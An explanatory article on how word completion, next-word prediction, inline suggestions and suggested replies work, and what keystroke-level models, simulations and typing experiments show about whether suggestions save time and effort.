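# Word completion and predictive text: what they do for writing and thought, and what they cost in personal messages

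## What predictive text is and how it works

Predictive text is software that suggests the rest of a word, command, sentence or message before the user has typed it. Phone keyboards show the suggestions as a row of words above the keys, email programs as grey text after the cursor, and command shells and code editors as names that appear when the user presses a key. The user can accept a suggestion or keep typing. That choice distinguishes predictive text from autocorrection, which replaces a word the user has already typed, usually when the user presses the space bar.

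Designers first built predictive text to save people keystrokes. Programs can now write whole messages, so researchers also ask whether suggestions save mental effort, whether they change what people write, and how it affects two friends when a machine supplies the kind words in a message between them.

### From one word to a whole message

Suppose Maya texts Tom that she has a fever and can't make dinner. Tom wants to reply that it's fine and he hopes she feels better.

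*Word completion* finishes a word the user has started. When the user types "No wor", for example, the keyboard offers "worries". *Next-word prediction* offers a word the user has not started, so "worries" appears after the user types "No" and a space. Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, and add that most early systems focused on completion, while most current ones do both.

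An *inline suggestion* is longer, usually a phrase or a sentence. Tom types "No worries," and the words "hope you feel better soon" appear at the cursor, where he can accept them with one tap or key press. Some researchers use "inline" for anything shown at the cursor, even half a word. A *suggested reply* is a complete answer that needs no typing. Tom sees three buttons under Maya's message, perhaps labeled "No problem!", "Feel better soon!" and "Another time?"

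With a *machine-drafted message*, Tom gives an instruction such as "tell her it's fine, be warm", and a language model writes the whole message. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible next words or characters, given the text so far. Tom sends the draft as his own, though it may be several sentences long and include an offer to bring soup that he hadn't thought of.

The amount of text a tool suggests changes the writer's job. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of tools for answering email on a phone, describes an earlier comparison by Fu and colleagues. People became editors and finished sooner when they were given suggestions for whole emails, but they felt a greater sense of agency and wrote more original content when the suggestions were single sentences. The tool in the 2025 study combines the two, offering sentences first and then an optional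 pass that improves the whole email.

### How a suggestion comes about

The program starts from the text so far, and programs differ in how much of it they use. *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) describes how the next-word model in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, predicts from what the user has already typed. Maya's fever would play no part in its predictions. An email program can use more. In *Gmail Smart Compose*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) gave their model the subject line, the previous email, the date and time, and the writer's locale. Adding the subject and previous email to one model lowered its log perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 3.39 to 3.26.

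The program uses this text to produce a ranked list of candidates. The crudest method, as Roy and colleagues describe it, is to look in a dictionary for words that match the typed letters. Typing "wor" would yield "word", "work", "world", "worries" and more. A better program weights each word by how common it is, which would probably put "work" or "world" first. A language model also uses the preceding words, so after "No" it should rank "worries" first.

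The probabilities in this small example are invented. The middle column shows the model's prediction after "No", and the last column shows what remains once Tom also types a "w".

| Next word | After "No" | After "No w" |
|---|---|---|
| worries | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| problem | 0.30 | 0 |
| way | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| wonder | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| all others (none begin with "w") | 0.20 | 0 |

Typing the "w" rules out every word that begins with another letter. The probabilities of the three remaining words add up to 0.50, and the program divides each by that total, so a probability of 0.45 becomes 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. The same model can therefore be used for both next-word prediction and word completion, and completion is easier because the user has already typed part of the word.

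Real models do this over far more words. The Gboard model in *Two Models are Better than One* computes a raw score for each of 9,502 dictionary words and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Older keyboards mostly used n-gram models, which estimate the next word from how often short runs of words occur in a large body of text. *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input* (2022) describes a typical n-gram model, which uses runs of three words and a vocabulary of 64,000 to 128,000 words. It predicts each word from only the two before it. In *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced this kind of model with a small neural network that uses more of the preceding text, and tested the change on millions of Gboard users. The share of words that users went back to change fell by between 0.26 and 1.19 percent of its former value, depending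 on the language and country. The gain is modest, but engineers had already been tuning the system for years. It also reflects how well the keyboard interpreted people's taps more than how useful they found its suggestions.

Phone keyboards have to interpret taps because fingers are wide and keys are small. Without correction, people hit the wrong letter 8 to 9 percent of the time, according to figures cited in *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues, 2017). The keyboard therefore combines two scores for each candidate word, one for how close the taps fell to its letters and one from the language model. If Tom hits "e" instead of "w" and types "eorries", the keyboard can still offer "worries".

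To suggest a phrase, Smart Compose, the inline system that Chen and colleagues built, keeps a handful of the best partial phrases, extends each with its most likely next words, keeps only the best results, and repeats until the phrases end. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the ones before. Say the model assigns 0.40 to "hope" after "No worries,", then 0.90 to "you", 0.60 to "feel" and 0.85 to "better" (invented numbers again). The product is about 0.18. Although each word after the first was more likely than not, by this estimate Tom would write exactly this phrase less than one time in five.

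Smart Compose then shows only its top candidate, and only if the candidate's score passes a threshold. A phrase's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so it shrinks with every added word. To avoid shutting out long phrases, the score averages the log probability over the length of the phrase. The engineers set the threshold by deciding how often suggestions should appear, and therefore how much to interrupt people, so a suggestion that passes can still be wrong. In tests of one of the smaller models on stored email, one-word suggestions that passed the threshold matched what the writer had written 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for two words and 32 percent for five. A mismatch is not always a failure, since the writer might have been content with the other wording.

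Suggested replies use a different kind of threshold. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a separate model that estimates how likely the user is to type a short answer to the email. If the estimate is too low, the system shows no suggestions. Otherwise it typically offers three replies, leaving out any that repeat each other and including a refusal if the other two are acceptances.

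The program then has to display its suggestions quickly. Ouyang and colleagues say a phone keyboard has about 20 milliseconds to respond visibly to a key press. Phones usually show three words in a bar above the keys, with the most likely in the middle, while desktop programs tend to show a single suggestion at the cursor or just below it. Tom can now accept the suggestion, accept it and edit it, or ignore it. If he ignores it and types another letter, the process runs again with the new text.

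### Closed lists and open-ended prose

Some completion involves no prediction of language. A command shell, which runs commands that the user types by name, can look up entries in a closed list of valid commands and files. Bolt Beranek and Newman, which built the TENEX operating system around 1970, described this method in its report on the system. A user who typed AVAIL and pressed the Escape key got AVAILABLE. If the letters matched more than one entry, the terminal rang its bell and waited for more. Typing a question mark listed every option allowed at that point.

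Shells still work this way, usually with the Tab key. GNU's *Letting Readline Type For You*, a page of the manual for the Bash shell, describes the order in which Bash searches for completions. Bash first checks for completion rules written for the command. If there are none, it looks at the first character of the text. A dollar sign means a variable, a tilde means a user name, and an at sign means the name of a computer. It tries any other text as a command. If nothing matches, it tries file names.

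Even when a closed list guarantees that a completion exists, automatic completion can cause errors. Dan Murphy, one of the TENEX developers, describes an example in *Origins and Development of TOPS-20*. The Berkeley Timesharing System, a predecessor of TENEX, completed a command as soon as the letters identified it. After COP, it filled in the Y of COPY. Fast typists had often typed the Y too, and the extra letter went into the space for the first file name. Someone who meant to copy OLDFIL to NEWFIL could end up with a command that made OLDFIL the destination, and in the worst cases this did major damage. Practice didn't fully help, because the shortest unambiguous form of a file name changed as people added and deleted files. The TENEX team decided that completion should happen only on request, which took one more keystroke.

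In a shell, then, the only uncertainty is which entry on the list the user means, and another letter or two will normally settle it. Prose has no such list. In an example from *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), an email proposes meeting on Tuesday or Wednesday, and the model's top candidate replies include "I can do Tuesday" and "I can do Wednesday". Both are fluent and likely, but which one is true depends on the recipient's calendar, and the email contains no information about that.

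Smart Reply chooses from a set of sentences approved for style and tone, which only resembles a closed list. The approval keeps out replies that are common in real email but awkward coming from a button, such as "thanks hon!", but it doesn't solve the Tuesday problem. Spelling is the part of prose closest to a true closed list. Keyboard makers clean their vocabularies by hand because, as *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input* observes, people treat the keyboard as a reference for how words are written.

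The most likely text can differ from what the writer means, even by one letter. Ouyang and colleagues imagine a keyboard that changes "you're far" to "you're fat", since the R and T keys are neighbours and the language model may rate the second phrase as more likely. Their keyboard adds a penalty for altering a word that is already valid. *Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases* (2017), citing earlier work by Arnold and colleagues, notes that a model that predicts more accurately does not necessarily make better suggestions, and that the difference matters more for phrases than for words. If Maya has cancelled dinner for the third time, Tom may want to say something other than "No worries", even if that is still the most likely reply based on other people's messages.

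### Cognitive load, recognition and recall

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on attention and working memory, the small store in which people hold and handle what they are currently thinking about. The concept comes from research on learning. *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation* divides it into intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the material and depends on what the person already knows, and extraneous load, which comes from how the material is taught. According to *Cognitive load, affect, and regulatory strategies*, the two add up, and performance suffers when the sum exceeds what working memory can hold. Better design can directly reduce extraneous load.

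In Tom's message, the intrinsic load is working out what to say to a sick friend. Hunting for keys and wondering how to spell a word are extraneous load. A good suggestion removes some of the extraneous load but also adds some, because Tom has to look away from his text, read the suggestion and decide whether to use it, even when he ends up rejecting it. Whether this reduces the extraneous load overall has to be measured.

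Suggestions might also make remembering easier. *Memory and Self* defines free recall as producing information without any help, and cued recall as producing it with a hint, such as the first letter of a name. Recognition is picking out the right item when it is shown among others. It is generally the easiest of the three. According to one theory of memory, this is because recall requires searching for an item and then checking that it is correct, while recognition requires only the check. *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance* notes that a multiple-choice test makes retrieval easier by putting the correct answer on the page.

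Interface designers have long used the distinction between recognition and recall. Nielsen's *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined* (2023) lists "recognition rather than recall" as the sixth of ten design rules unchanged since 1994. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Recognition is Easy; Recall is Hard* applies the distinction to command lines and menus. Completion in a shell falls between the two. A user who types VER and presses Escape has to recall only the beginning of the file name. A user who types a question mark only has to recognise the right entry, a feature Murphy calls a "menu on demand".

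The comparison fits prose less well. A recognition test has a correct answer that the person has come across before, as does a half-remembered spelling or a colleague's surname. But Tom may not have composed his reply to Maya yet, even in his head. If he hasn't, there is nothing for him to recognise on the three buttons, so he judges whether one of them will do. That may well be easier than writing, but he can do it without ever working out what he wanted to say.

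### A short history

Quartz reports that some scholars see a forerunner of predictive text in mid-twentieth-century Chinese typewriters, whose layouts placed characters that often occur together side by side. On computers, the idea developed in both equipment for people with disabilities and programming. Roy and colleagues trace word suggestions to systems that help people communicate when speech or ordinary typing is difficult. In programming, Christopher Longuet-Higgins described a computer-assisted typewriter in 1967 that would finish words such as BEGIN after the programmer had typed one or two symbols. The Berkeley Timesharing System completed commands and file names automatically. TENEX kept the feature, despite objections that completing commands wasted the computer's time, but made users press a key to trigger it. By April 1972, seven sites outside Bolt Beranek and Newman were running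 TENEX.

Mobile phones of the 1990s had three or four letters on each number key. T9, which Tegic released in 1997, let people press a key once for each letter and looked up the words that matched, so 8-4-3 gave "the". Cliff Kushler, one of its inventors, had earlier worked on products for people unable to speak.

Touchscreens brought full keyboards to phones, but people misplaced their taps, so the keyboards needed a language model to correct words. The same model could also complete words and predict the next one. Google then added suggested replies to email in the mid-2010s and inline suggestions a few years later. The size of the models depended on where they ran. The network that Zhang and colleagues put on phones in 2024 has 6.4 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Chen and colleagues, whose model ran on Google's servers, had tried versions with up to 507 million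 in 2019. Tools that write whole drafts from a one-line instruction came last, and they use language models much larger than either of these.

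## When a suggestion saves effort: models of cost and benefit

Researchers often measure predictive text by its keystroke savings, the share of a text's characters that the user did not have to type. Kristensson and Müllners (2021), in *Design and Analysis of Intelligent Text Entry Systems with Function Structure Models*, give the formula

KS = (1 − a/b) × 100%

where a is the number of keystrokes the user makes with suggestions and b is the number without them.

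Typing Tom's phrase "hope you feel better soon" in full takes 25 keystrokes, including the four spaces. If he instead types "y" for "you" and the first two letters of every other word, and each time the word he wants appears above the keys, he can tap it to complete the word and add the space. He then types nine letters and makes five taps, for a total of 14 keystrokes, so his keystroke savings are 1 − 14/25, or 44 percent.

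Tom still finishes later than he would have by typing the whole phrase. At a quarter of a second per key, the full phrase takes 6.25 seconds. With suggestions, the nine letters take 2.25 seconds. If each look at the suggestions takes 0.4 seconds and each selection 0.76, choosing the five words adds 5.8 seconds, for a total of 8.05. He has pressed 44 percent fewer keys but taken 29 percent longer, even though he found the right word every time he looked.

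Keystroke savings count a tap on a suggestion the same as any other keystroke. They leave out the time Tom takes to look, read, decide, move his thumb off the letters, and then find his place again and resume typing. While he reads the suggestions, he can't use his eyes to guide his thumbs or check for mistakes. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (Li and Feit, 2026) cites a finding that selecting a suggestion can cost up to three times as much as an ordinary keystroke.

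### The break-even point

A simple formula shows when one look is worth the time. Let p be the chance that the keyboard is showing the wanted word, n the number of keystrokes left in the word, k the time per keystroke, s the time to select a suggestion and c the time to look. Tom pays c whether or not the word is there. If it is, he avoids nk seconds of typing and spends s seconds selecting. The expected gain is therefore

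p(nk − s) − c

Setting this to zero gives the break-even point, n = (s + c/p) / k. With p = 0.65, s = 0.76 seconds and c = 0.4 seconds, a person who takes 0.25 seconds per key (48 words per minute) breaks even when about 5.5 keystrokes remain, and a person who takes 0.15 seconds (80 words per minute) breaks even when about 9.2 remain.

| Keystrokes left | Example, counting the space | Gain at 0.25 s per key | Gain at 0.15 s per key |
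|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "feel" after "fe" | −0.41 s | −0.60 s |
| 5 | "better" after "be" | −0.08 s | −0.41 s |
| 8 | "restaurant" after "res" | +0.41 s | −0.11 s |
| 12 | "congratulations" after "cong" | +1.06 s | +0.28 s |

Fast typists gain less because the typing they avoid would have taken little time. Even a keyboard whose suggestions were always right (p = 1) wouldn't help much with short words, because the slower of these two typists would still need 4.6 keystrokes left in the word to break even.

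The selection time comes from Li and Feit, who took it from eye-tracking recordings of people typing on phones. They also put the average gaze shift at 0.2 seconds. The value of c covers two shifts, one to the suggestions and one back, with no extra time for reading. Both typing speeds fall within the range Li and Feit simulated, 0.15 to 0.35 seconds per key.

The chance that any single look succeeds, p, is probably lower than 65 percent. Li and Feit's suggestion system offered the right word for 65 percent of test words at some point before the word was complete, and on average the word appeared only after 54 percent of its letters had been typed. With p = 0.4, the slower typist's break-even point rises from 5.5 keystrokes to 7. But someone who keeps typing while glancing at the suggestions loses less than 0.4 seconds per look. The example is better evidence that looking rarely saves time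 on short words than it is for any exact cutoff.

### Keystroke-level models

A keystroke-level model divides a task into small steps, assigns a time to each and adds up the times. Rehabilitation researchers Heidi Koester and Simon Levine began building such models for word prediction in the late 1980s, when its main users were people who could not use a standard keyboard.

*Modeling of User Performance with Computer Access and Alternative Communication Systems* (Horstmann and Levine, 1989), an early study that Koester published under the name Horstmann, modeled how people type by pressing one or two switches. The computer highlights the rows of a letter grid one after another. The user hits the switch at the right row, then again at the right letter. The model described this process in seven statements, and used 29 for PACA, a system that added lists of predicted words. Each statement the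 user carried out added 0.1 seconds of thinking, plus the time for any action it contained, such as 0.2 seconds to hit the switch.

Horstmann and Levine's model predicted 3.58 words per minute with letters alone, 3.16 with a prediction system called PAL and 2.92 with another called PACA. Users had to search the lists for each word, and 30 percent of words weren't there. The words they did find were often too short to make up for the time spent searching. Even when the researchers assumed that every word in PACA's dictionary would appear on its first list, its predicted speed rose only to 3.01.

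These were calculations based on times from general research on people without impairments. *Validation of a keystroke-level model for a text entry system* (Levine and Koester, 1994) compared a later model with what people did. The model's predictions of how much word prediction would change people's speed were off by 11 percentage points for able-bodied people and 53 for people with spinal cord injuries. Using times from the participants' own data reduced the average error to 6 points. The model's list of steps was apparently about right, and most of the error came from the assumed times.

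Even that success came under favourable conditions. Smith (2007), in *Exploring Human Computer Interaction and Its Implications on Modeling*, points out that Koester and Levine told participants which strategy to follow and discarded data that included errors. In ordinary typing, people choose when to look at the suggestions, and they make mistakes.

In *Model simulations of user performance with word prediction*, Koester and Levine (1998) varied the user's abilities, the strategy and the system together. Kristensson and Müllners object that Koester and Levine represented better predictions by giving the simulated user easier phrases instead of changing the language model. The results therefore depended on the particular phrases, and testing another level of prediction quality would have required a new user study.

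### Simulating strategies

Kristensson and Müllners built a simulation that could vary both the user's strategy and the quality of the predictions. The simulated user copies phrases from emails that people wrote on mobile devices. Each keystroke takes 0.26 seconds, and looking at the predictions and reacting to them takes 0.45 seconds. The user's strategy has three rules: how long a word must be before the user considers predictions, how many letters to type before looking, and when to give up and type the rest of the word.

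A user who takes 0.26 seconds per key types about 46 words per minute without predictions. Predictions raised this speed by up to 2.9 words per minute or lowered it by up to 8.8, depending on the user's strategy. Kristensson's (2021) article for general readers, *Do you use predictive text?*, rounds these figures down to two and eight. The best strategy was to ignore predictions for words of fewer than six letters and to type three letters of longer words before looking. Looking before typing any letters always slowed the user down.

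The best strategy saved only 9.4 percent of keystrokes. Strategies that saved more than 40 percent made the user slower, as in Tom's example. To save that many keystrokes, the user has to check the suggestions early and often, even for short words, and each check takes longer than a keystroke.

The break-even formula helps explain the six-letter rule. Under the best strategy, the simulated typist found the right word in 63 percent of looks. Selecting a word in this simulation takes 0.26 seconds, the same as any keystroke, so the break-even point is about 3.7 remaining keystrokes. After three letters, a six-letter word has four keystrokes left, counting the space, and a five-letter word has three. The six-letter word barely passes the break-even point, which is why even the best strategy gains so little. At 0.65 seconds per key, the slowest typing that Kristensson and Müllners simulated, the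 break-even point falls to about two keystrokes, so slow typists can benefit from predictions that would delay fast ones.

The simulation used phrases fixed in advance, so it could vary prediction quality by sometimes replacing the language model's predictions with the correct word. As predictions improved, the best strategy was to look at them earlier and for shorter words.

Kristensson and Müllners used a simulation to estimate how much a strategy would help, not to predict what real people do. The gain of 2.9 words per minute is for a user who follows the best rule on every word. The simulation doesn't show how many people use that strategy.

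### A simulated typist that learns

WSTypist, the model that Li and Feit built, has no fixed strategy. It learns one by trial and error. At each step, the program chooses where to look (the keyboard, the suggestions or the text) and what the finger should do (type the next letter, delete one, pick a suggestion or wait). Its estimate of how much of the word it has typed becomes less certain the longer it goes without checking the text. Seeing the wanted word among the suggestions also removes any doubt about its spelling. At the end of each word, the program receives a reward, which in slightly simplified notation is

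R = A − γ(T/L) + P × I

A is an accuracy score that falls when errors remain in the word. T is the time taken, L is the length of the word, and γ sets how much speed matters. I is 1 if the program picked a suggestion and 0 if it did not.

P is the reliance parameter, a bonus for using a suggestion whether or not it saves time. Li and Feit included it because earlier studies had found that people use suggestions even when doing so doesn't make them faster. They propose several reasons, including reduced mental effort, habit and the satisfaction of seeing the right word appear.

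After Li and Feit fitted the program's settings to the eye-tracking data, its average behaviour came within one standard deviation of people's on every measure, including typing speed, errors and how often they looked at the suggestions without picking one. This agreement is weak evidence of what P represents, because a person who finds suggestions restful and one who taps them out of habit could both have a high P.

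Li and Feit then used WSTypist to test keyboards that would be expensive to try on people. In one test they varied accuracy, the share of words the keyboard suggested before they were fully typed. As accuracy rose from 20 percent, the program picked more suggestions and saved slightly more keystrokes. But at 80 percent, it looked at the suggestions without picking one much more often, and typing slowed. With perfect accuracy, typing speed clearly increased. Li and Feit conclude that 60 to 70 percent is the best trade-off, and that a better algorithm may be worth releasing only if its accuracy can go well beyond 80 percent.

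Their explanation is that the program came to rely too much on the suggestions but could not predict when they would fail. This is plausible, since a keyboard that is usually right encourages people to look at its suggestions, and looking takes time even when the suggestions are wrong. But the result comes from four trained copies of the program, and the bonus for picking suggestions encourages them to look even when it slows them down. Real users might learn to look less. The 60–70 percent range is a hypothesis that needs testing on people before keyboard makers treat it as a target.

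Two other tests fit the break-even formula more directly. The program typed 49 words per minute when the keyboard favoured longer words and 41 when it favoured shorter ones. Moving the top suggestion into the text field, where the typist looks anyway, raised speed from 43 to 52 words per minute and cut gaze shifts per word from 1.21 to 0.82.

### When to show an inline suggestion

When suggestions appear in a row above the keys, the user decides whether to look at them. An inline suggestion appears where the user is already looking, so the program has to decide whether it is worth the interruption. Smart Compose shows a suggestion only when the model's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) asked whether a program could do better by accounting for the effort of reading suggestions.

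They score each decision in units of the time it takes to write one character. Showing nothing scores zero. For a suggestion of length L, the score is

- (1 − r)L − g if the user accepts it
- −rL − g if the user ignores it

Here r is the effort of reading each character and g is the effort of moving the eyes. Chitnis and colleagues initially set r at 40/521 and g at 60/521, because they estimated that it takes 40 milliseconds to read a character, 60 to move the eyes to the suggestion and back, and 521 to write a character with a device that reads handwriting from muscle signals. A five-character suggestion then scores about 4.5 if the user accepts it and −0.5 if not, so even an unlikely suggestion can be worth showing.

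The program might still do better to wait for another letter. Suppose the user has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". A program that considers only the present step will show one of them if its expected score is positive. A program that looks ahead also takes into account that the next letter will reveal the right word, though waiting for it saves one character fewer. With the original reading cost, both programs should guess, but if r is 0.4, the program that looks ahead should wait. Chitnis and colleagues found that, among the 500 words their language model rated most likely, the two approaches differed in at most about 2 percent of situations.

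They then trained several programs to choose when to show suggestions, using a simulated user who never makes typos and always accepts a correct suggestion. The best program scored 9.37 on average, compared with 9.27 for a fixed threshold of 30 percent confidence, a difference too small to be meaningful. Another program saved the most characters but scored lower because it showed too many wrong suggestions.

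To measure how much suggestions slow typing, Chitnis and colleagues asked nine people to copy 42 sentences on a keyboard, with and without suggestions, and compared how long they took to press the same key at the same point in the text. A suggestion delayed the next key by about 9 milliseconds if it was right and 50 if it was wrong, and longer suggestions did not cause longer delays. In a simulation using these delays, the user typed fastest when the top suggestion was always shown.

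These delays are far smaller than the 0.4 seconds in the phone example, partly because the eyes hardly have to move. The comparison requires the same key press in both conditions, so it covers only moments when people carried on typing, not the time they took to decide to accept a suggestion and press Tab. Chitnis and colleagues don't recommend showing suggestions all the time, since earlier research found that users dislike it. They conclude that future work should aim to make typing more pleasant, not only faster.

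### What the models assume about the writer

All these models assume the user already knows what to say. Kristensson and Müllners give their simulated user a phrase to copy, Li and Feit give WSTypist a target word, and Chitnis and colleagues' simulated user starts with a complete sentence in mind. This makes p easy to define, because there is always one correct word.

Tom may spend eight seconds wondering whether to tell Maya "hope you feel better soon" or offer to bring her dinner. A suggestion could give him a phrase he likes and end the pause, or it could interrupt him just as he was about to think of the offer. Either effect could outweigh the fractions of a second in the break-even table, but the formula includes neither. Chitnis and colleagues' simulation, like the tests of Smart Compose on stored email, counts any wording other than the planned one as wrong. The researchers propose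 judging suggestions by meaning instead, and note that people writing freely may respond differently from people copying sentences.

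## Typing experiments: speed, attention and perceived effort

Simulated typists follow the rules or rewards researchers give them. To see what people do, researchers usually run a transcription task, in which participants copy sentences from the screen while a program times them. Copying makes speeds easy to compare because researchers know which word each person is trying to type. A composition task, in which people write something of their own, is closer to texting a friend but harder to score.

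### Showing suggestions more or less readily

Quinn and Zhai's *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016) compared three versions of a phone keyboard in a transcription task. One always showed suggestions, one never did, and one showed them only when their estimated probability passed a threshold. The more readily the keyboard showed suggestions, the fewer keys people pressed and the more they liked it, but the slower they typed on average.

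Quinn and Zhai controlled when suggestions appeared, so slow typists' own choices can't explain the difference in speed. But Roy and colleagues point out that the experiment prevented typing errors. On an ordinary phone, people can also tap a suggestion to fix a mistyped word. The experiment excluded that benefit, so it may overstate how much suggestions slow down people who make many mistakes.

### Accuracy on three devices

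Roy and colleagues asked how good suggestions have to be before they help. They had 36 people copy phrases on their own desktop computers, tablets and phones, with a bar of three suggestions on each. Participants laid the tablet on a table to type with all their fingers. They held the phone in one hand and typed with the thumb of that hand, which the researchers expected to be slow.

Accuracy in this experiment means the largest share of characters a person could skip by accepting every correct suggestion as soon as it appeared. If the keyboard suggests "calm" after the person types "ca", they can skip three of five characters, counting the space, so accuracy for that word is 60 percent. The tap that accepts the suggestion doesn't count as a keystroke here, so the savings look larger than under the formula in the previous section.

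The researchers set the accuracy of suggestions at 10, 50 or 90 percent and assigned 12 people to each level. At 90 percent, someone copying a 30-character phrase could type three characters and get the rest from suggestions. Apple's software for desktop computers reached 69 percent on the same set of phrases when it could offer three words.

Everyone first copied ten phrases without suggestions. The table compares those speeds, in words per minute, with the averages across all three accuracy levels.

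| Device | Speed without suggestions | Speed with suggestions | Keystrokes saved, all levels | Keystrokes saved at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 76.5 | 68.2 | 5% | 15% |
| Tablet | 35.0 | 32.6 | 22% | 55% |
| Phone | 29.9 | 30.8 | 26% | 62% |

Suggestions didn't speed up typing on desktop computers, even at 90 percent accuracy. They did speed up typing on tablets and phones, but typically only at 90 percent accuracy and mainly for slow typists.

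Averaged over the three devices, people typed about 47 words per minute without suggestions. With suggestions, the group whose suggestions were 10 percent accurate typed 38.2 words per minute, about nine fewer, and the group whose suggestions were 90 percent accurate typed 50.4, about three more. The test without suggestions always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of either change. They can't easily explain the gap of 12 words per minute between the two groups, whose speeds without suggestions were almost the same.

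The fastest typist in the experiment had a large effect on the result for poor suggestions. This person was in the 10 percent group and, unlike other fast typists, kept using the suggestions. Their speed on one device fell by 79 words per minute. With 12 people and three devices in the group, that drop accounts for roughly two of the nine words per minute.

Most participants were better judges of when suggestions would help. When suggestions were 10 or 50 percent accurate, participants saved only 15 percent of the keystrokes they could have saved. At 90 percent accuracy, they saved half, and about 70 percent on phones. Fast typists used suggestions less than slow ones at every accuracy level.

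### Slow typists and the choice to use suggestions

*How do People Type on Mobile Devices* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) reports on a transcription task run on a typing-test website. The 37,370 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences on their own phones, with their usual keyboard features. People who used no suggestions, autocorrection or swiping averaged 34.8 words per minute. Those who used only word suggestions averaged 32.8, and those who used only autocorrection averaged 43.4.

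People who took more of their words from suggestions tended to type slightly more slowly. The correlation was −0.183, which means that about 3 percent of the variation in typing speed went with variation in the use of suggestions. In a subsample of 1,475 people that better matched the US population, Palin and colleagues found no significant difference between people who used only suggestions and people who used no aids.

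The website couldn't record directly which features people used, so the researchers inferred this from how the text changed. They tested the method on 15 people whose screens they had filmed. It found 71 of the 87 times people used a suggestion, but it also wrongly counted 31 other events as suggestion use, most of them ordinary key presses.

Even with perfect records, these data couldn't prove that suggestions slow people down, because the volunteers chose whether to use them. Suppose Tom types 30 words per minute without suggestions and 32 with them, while Maya types 45 and ignores them. Tom is 13 words per minute slower than Maya, even though suggestions make him faster. Palin and colleagues found that people typed more slowly if they were older adults, used one finger or rarely wrote in English. Any of these groups might rely more on suggestions. It is also unclear why autocorrection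 users typed fast. Autocorrection may speed people up, or fast typists may make more of the slips that trigger it.

People also chose whether to take the test and whether to finish it. More than 260,000 people started, but only 19 percent typed all 15 sentences and answered the questionnaire. Many of the volunteers were young women from the United States with an interest in typing.

Lehmann, Kornecki and colleagues analysed data from 15,162 people in *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* (2023), adjusting for each person's natural typing speed. Slower typists used suggestions more often, as in the example of Tom and Maya, but unlike Tom, they became even slower when they used them.

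The adjustment makes it much harder to attribute the slowdown to differences in who uses suggestions, but it doesn't account for which words they use them for. Lehmann and colleagues found that a word's length and frequency help predict whether someone will pick it from the list. If people use suggestions for words they would have typed slowly anyway, suggestions will look slower than they are. Quinn and Zhai's experiment is smaller but avoids much of this problem, and it also found a slowdown.

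### Where people look

Typing speed doesn't show whether people lose time by looking at wrong suggestions or by passing over right ones. Li and Feit (2025), in *How We Type with Word Suggestions*, tracked the eye movements of people who already used suggestions in daily life. Participants copied and composed text on their own phones and keyboards. Nine typed without autocorrection and 18 with it.

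Li and Feit's 2026 paper on WSTypist, the simulated typist described earlier, gives the averages from this study. Out of every 100 words, people looked at the suggestions for 56, picking one for 18 of those and none for the other 38. Li and Feit's "failure" rate of 68 percent is 38 divided by 56, so it excludes the 44 words people typed without looking at the suggestions.

Screen recordings showed that keyboard shortcomings, such as not offering the right word, explained only about half of the failed checks. In 43.6 percent of cases, people looked at the correct word in the list and then typed it by hand. Li and Feit give this figure while explaining the failed checks, so it is probably a share of those. If so, people rejected a correct suggestion for about 17 of every 100 words, almost as often as they accepted one.

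Some of these decisions made sense. Once Tom has looked at the list, the time spent looking is already gone, so he only has to compare selecting the word with typing the rest of it. Using the times from the break-even example, three more keystrokes take 0.75 seconds and a selection takes 0.76, so he loses nothing by typing. With eight keystrokes left, typing takes over a second longer than selecting. He might still type it if his thumb was already moving to the next letter, or if his eyes landed on the word before he had taken in what it was.

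The participants directed 20 percent of their gaze at the suggestions and saved 14 percent of their keystrokes. Li and Feit conclude that how people check suggestions doesn't match how well the suggestions work, and that this checking slows their typing even though they use suggestions every day. Practice may not correct the habit because each loss is so small. A typist would hardly notice losing 0.4 seconds to a useless glance, but would notice when "congratulations" appeared after four letters.

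People typing with two thumbs averaged 48.7 words per minute and picked suggestions for 13 percent of words, while those typing with one finger averaged 36.5 words per minute and picked suggestions for 23 percent. Roy and colleagues also found, across devices, that people use suggestions more when typing is slow.

Autocorrection also seems to affect how often people use suggestions. People with and without it looked at the suggestions equally often, for 56 percent of words, but those without it picked one for 23 percent of words, compared with 15 percent for those who had it. People without it may have been using the list to fix mistakes that autocorrection would have fixed. However, one group had only nine people, so the difference could also come from their personal habits.

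### Why people like suggestions that slow them down

Participants in Quinn and Zhai's study preferred the keyboard that made them slower. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, people were more satisfied and less distracted when the suggestions were 90 percent accurate than when they were 10 or 50 percent accurate. Desktop users did not type faster with the more accurate suggestions, but the researchers found no sign that their satisfaction depended less on accuracy than other participants' did.

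One possible reason is physical effort. Someone who types with one thumb may prefer waiting half a second to making six small, precise taps. Both experiments found that people pressed fewer keys when suggestions were more available or more accurate, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Roy and colleagues measured perceived effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding a task was on six scales, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration. More accurate suggestions didn't significantly change ratings of mental demand, effort or frustration. The effect on physical demand was borderline.

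These ratings are weak evidence against the idea that suggestions save effort. Each accuracy level had only 12 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. More importantly, participants filled in the questionnaire only after typing with suggestions. Their answers can show whether typing feels easier when suggestions are more accurate, but not whether it feels easier with suggestions than without them.

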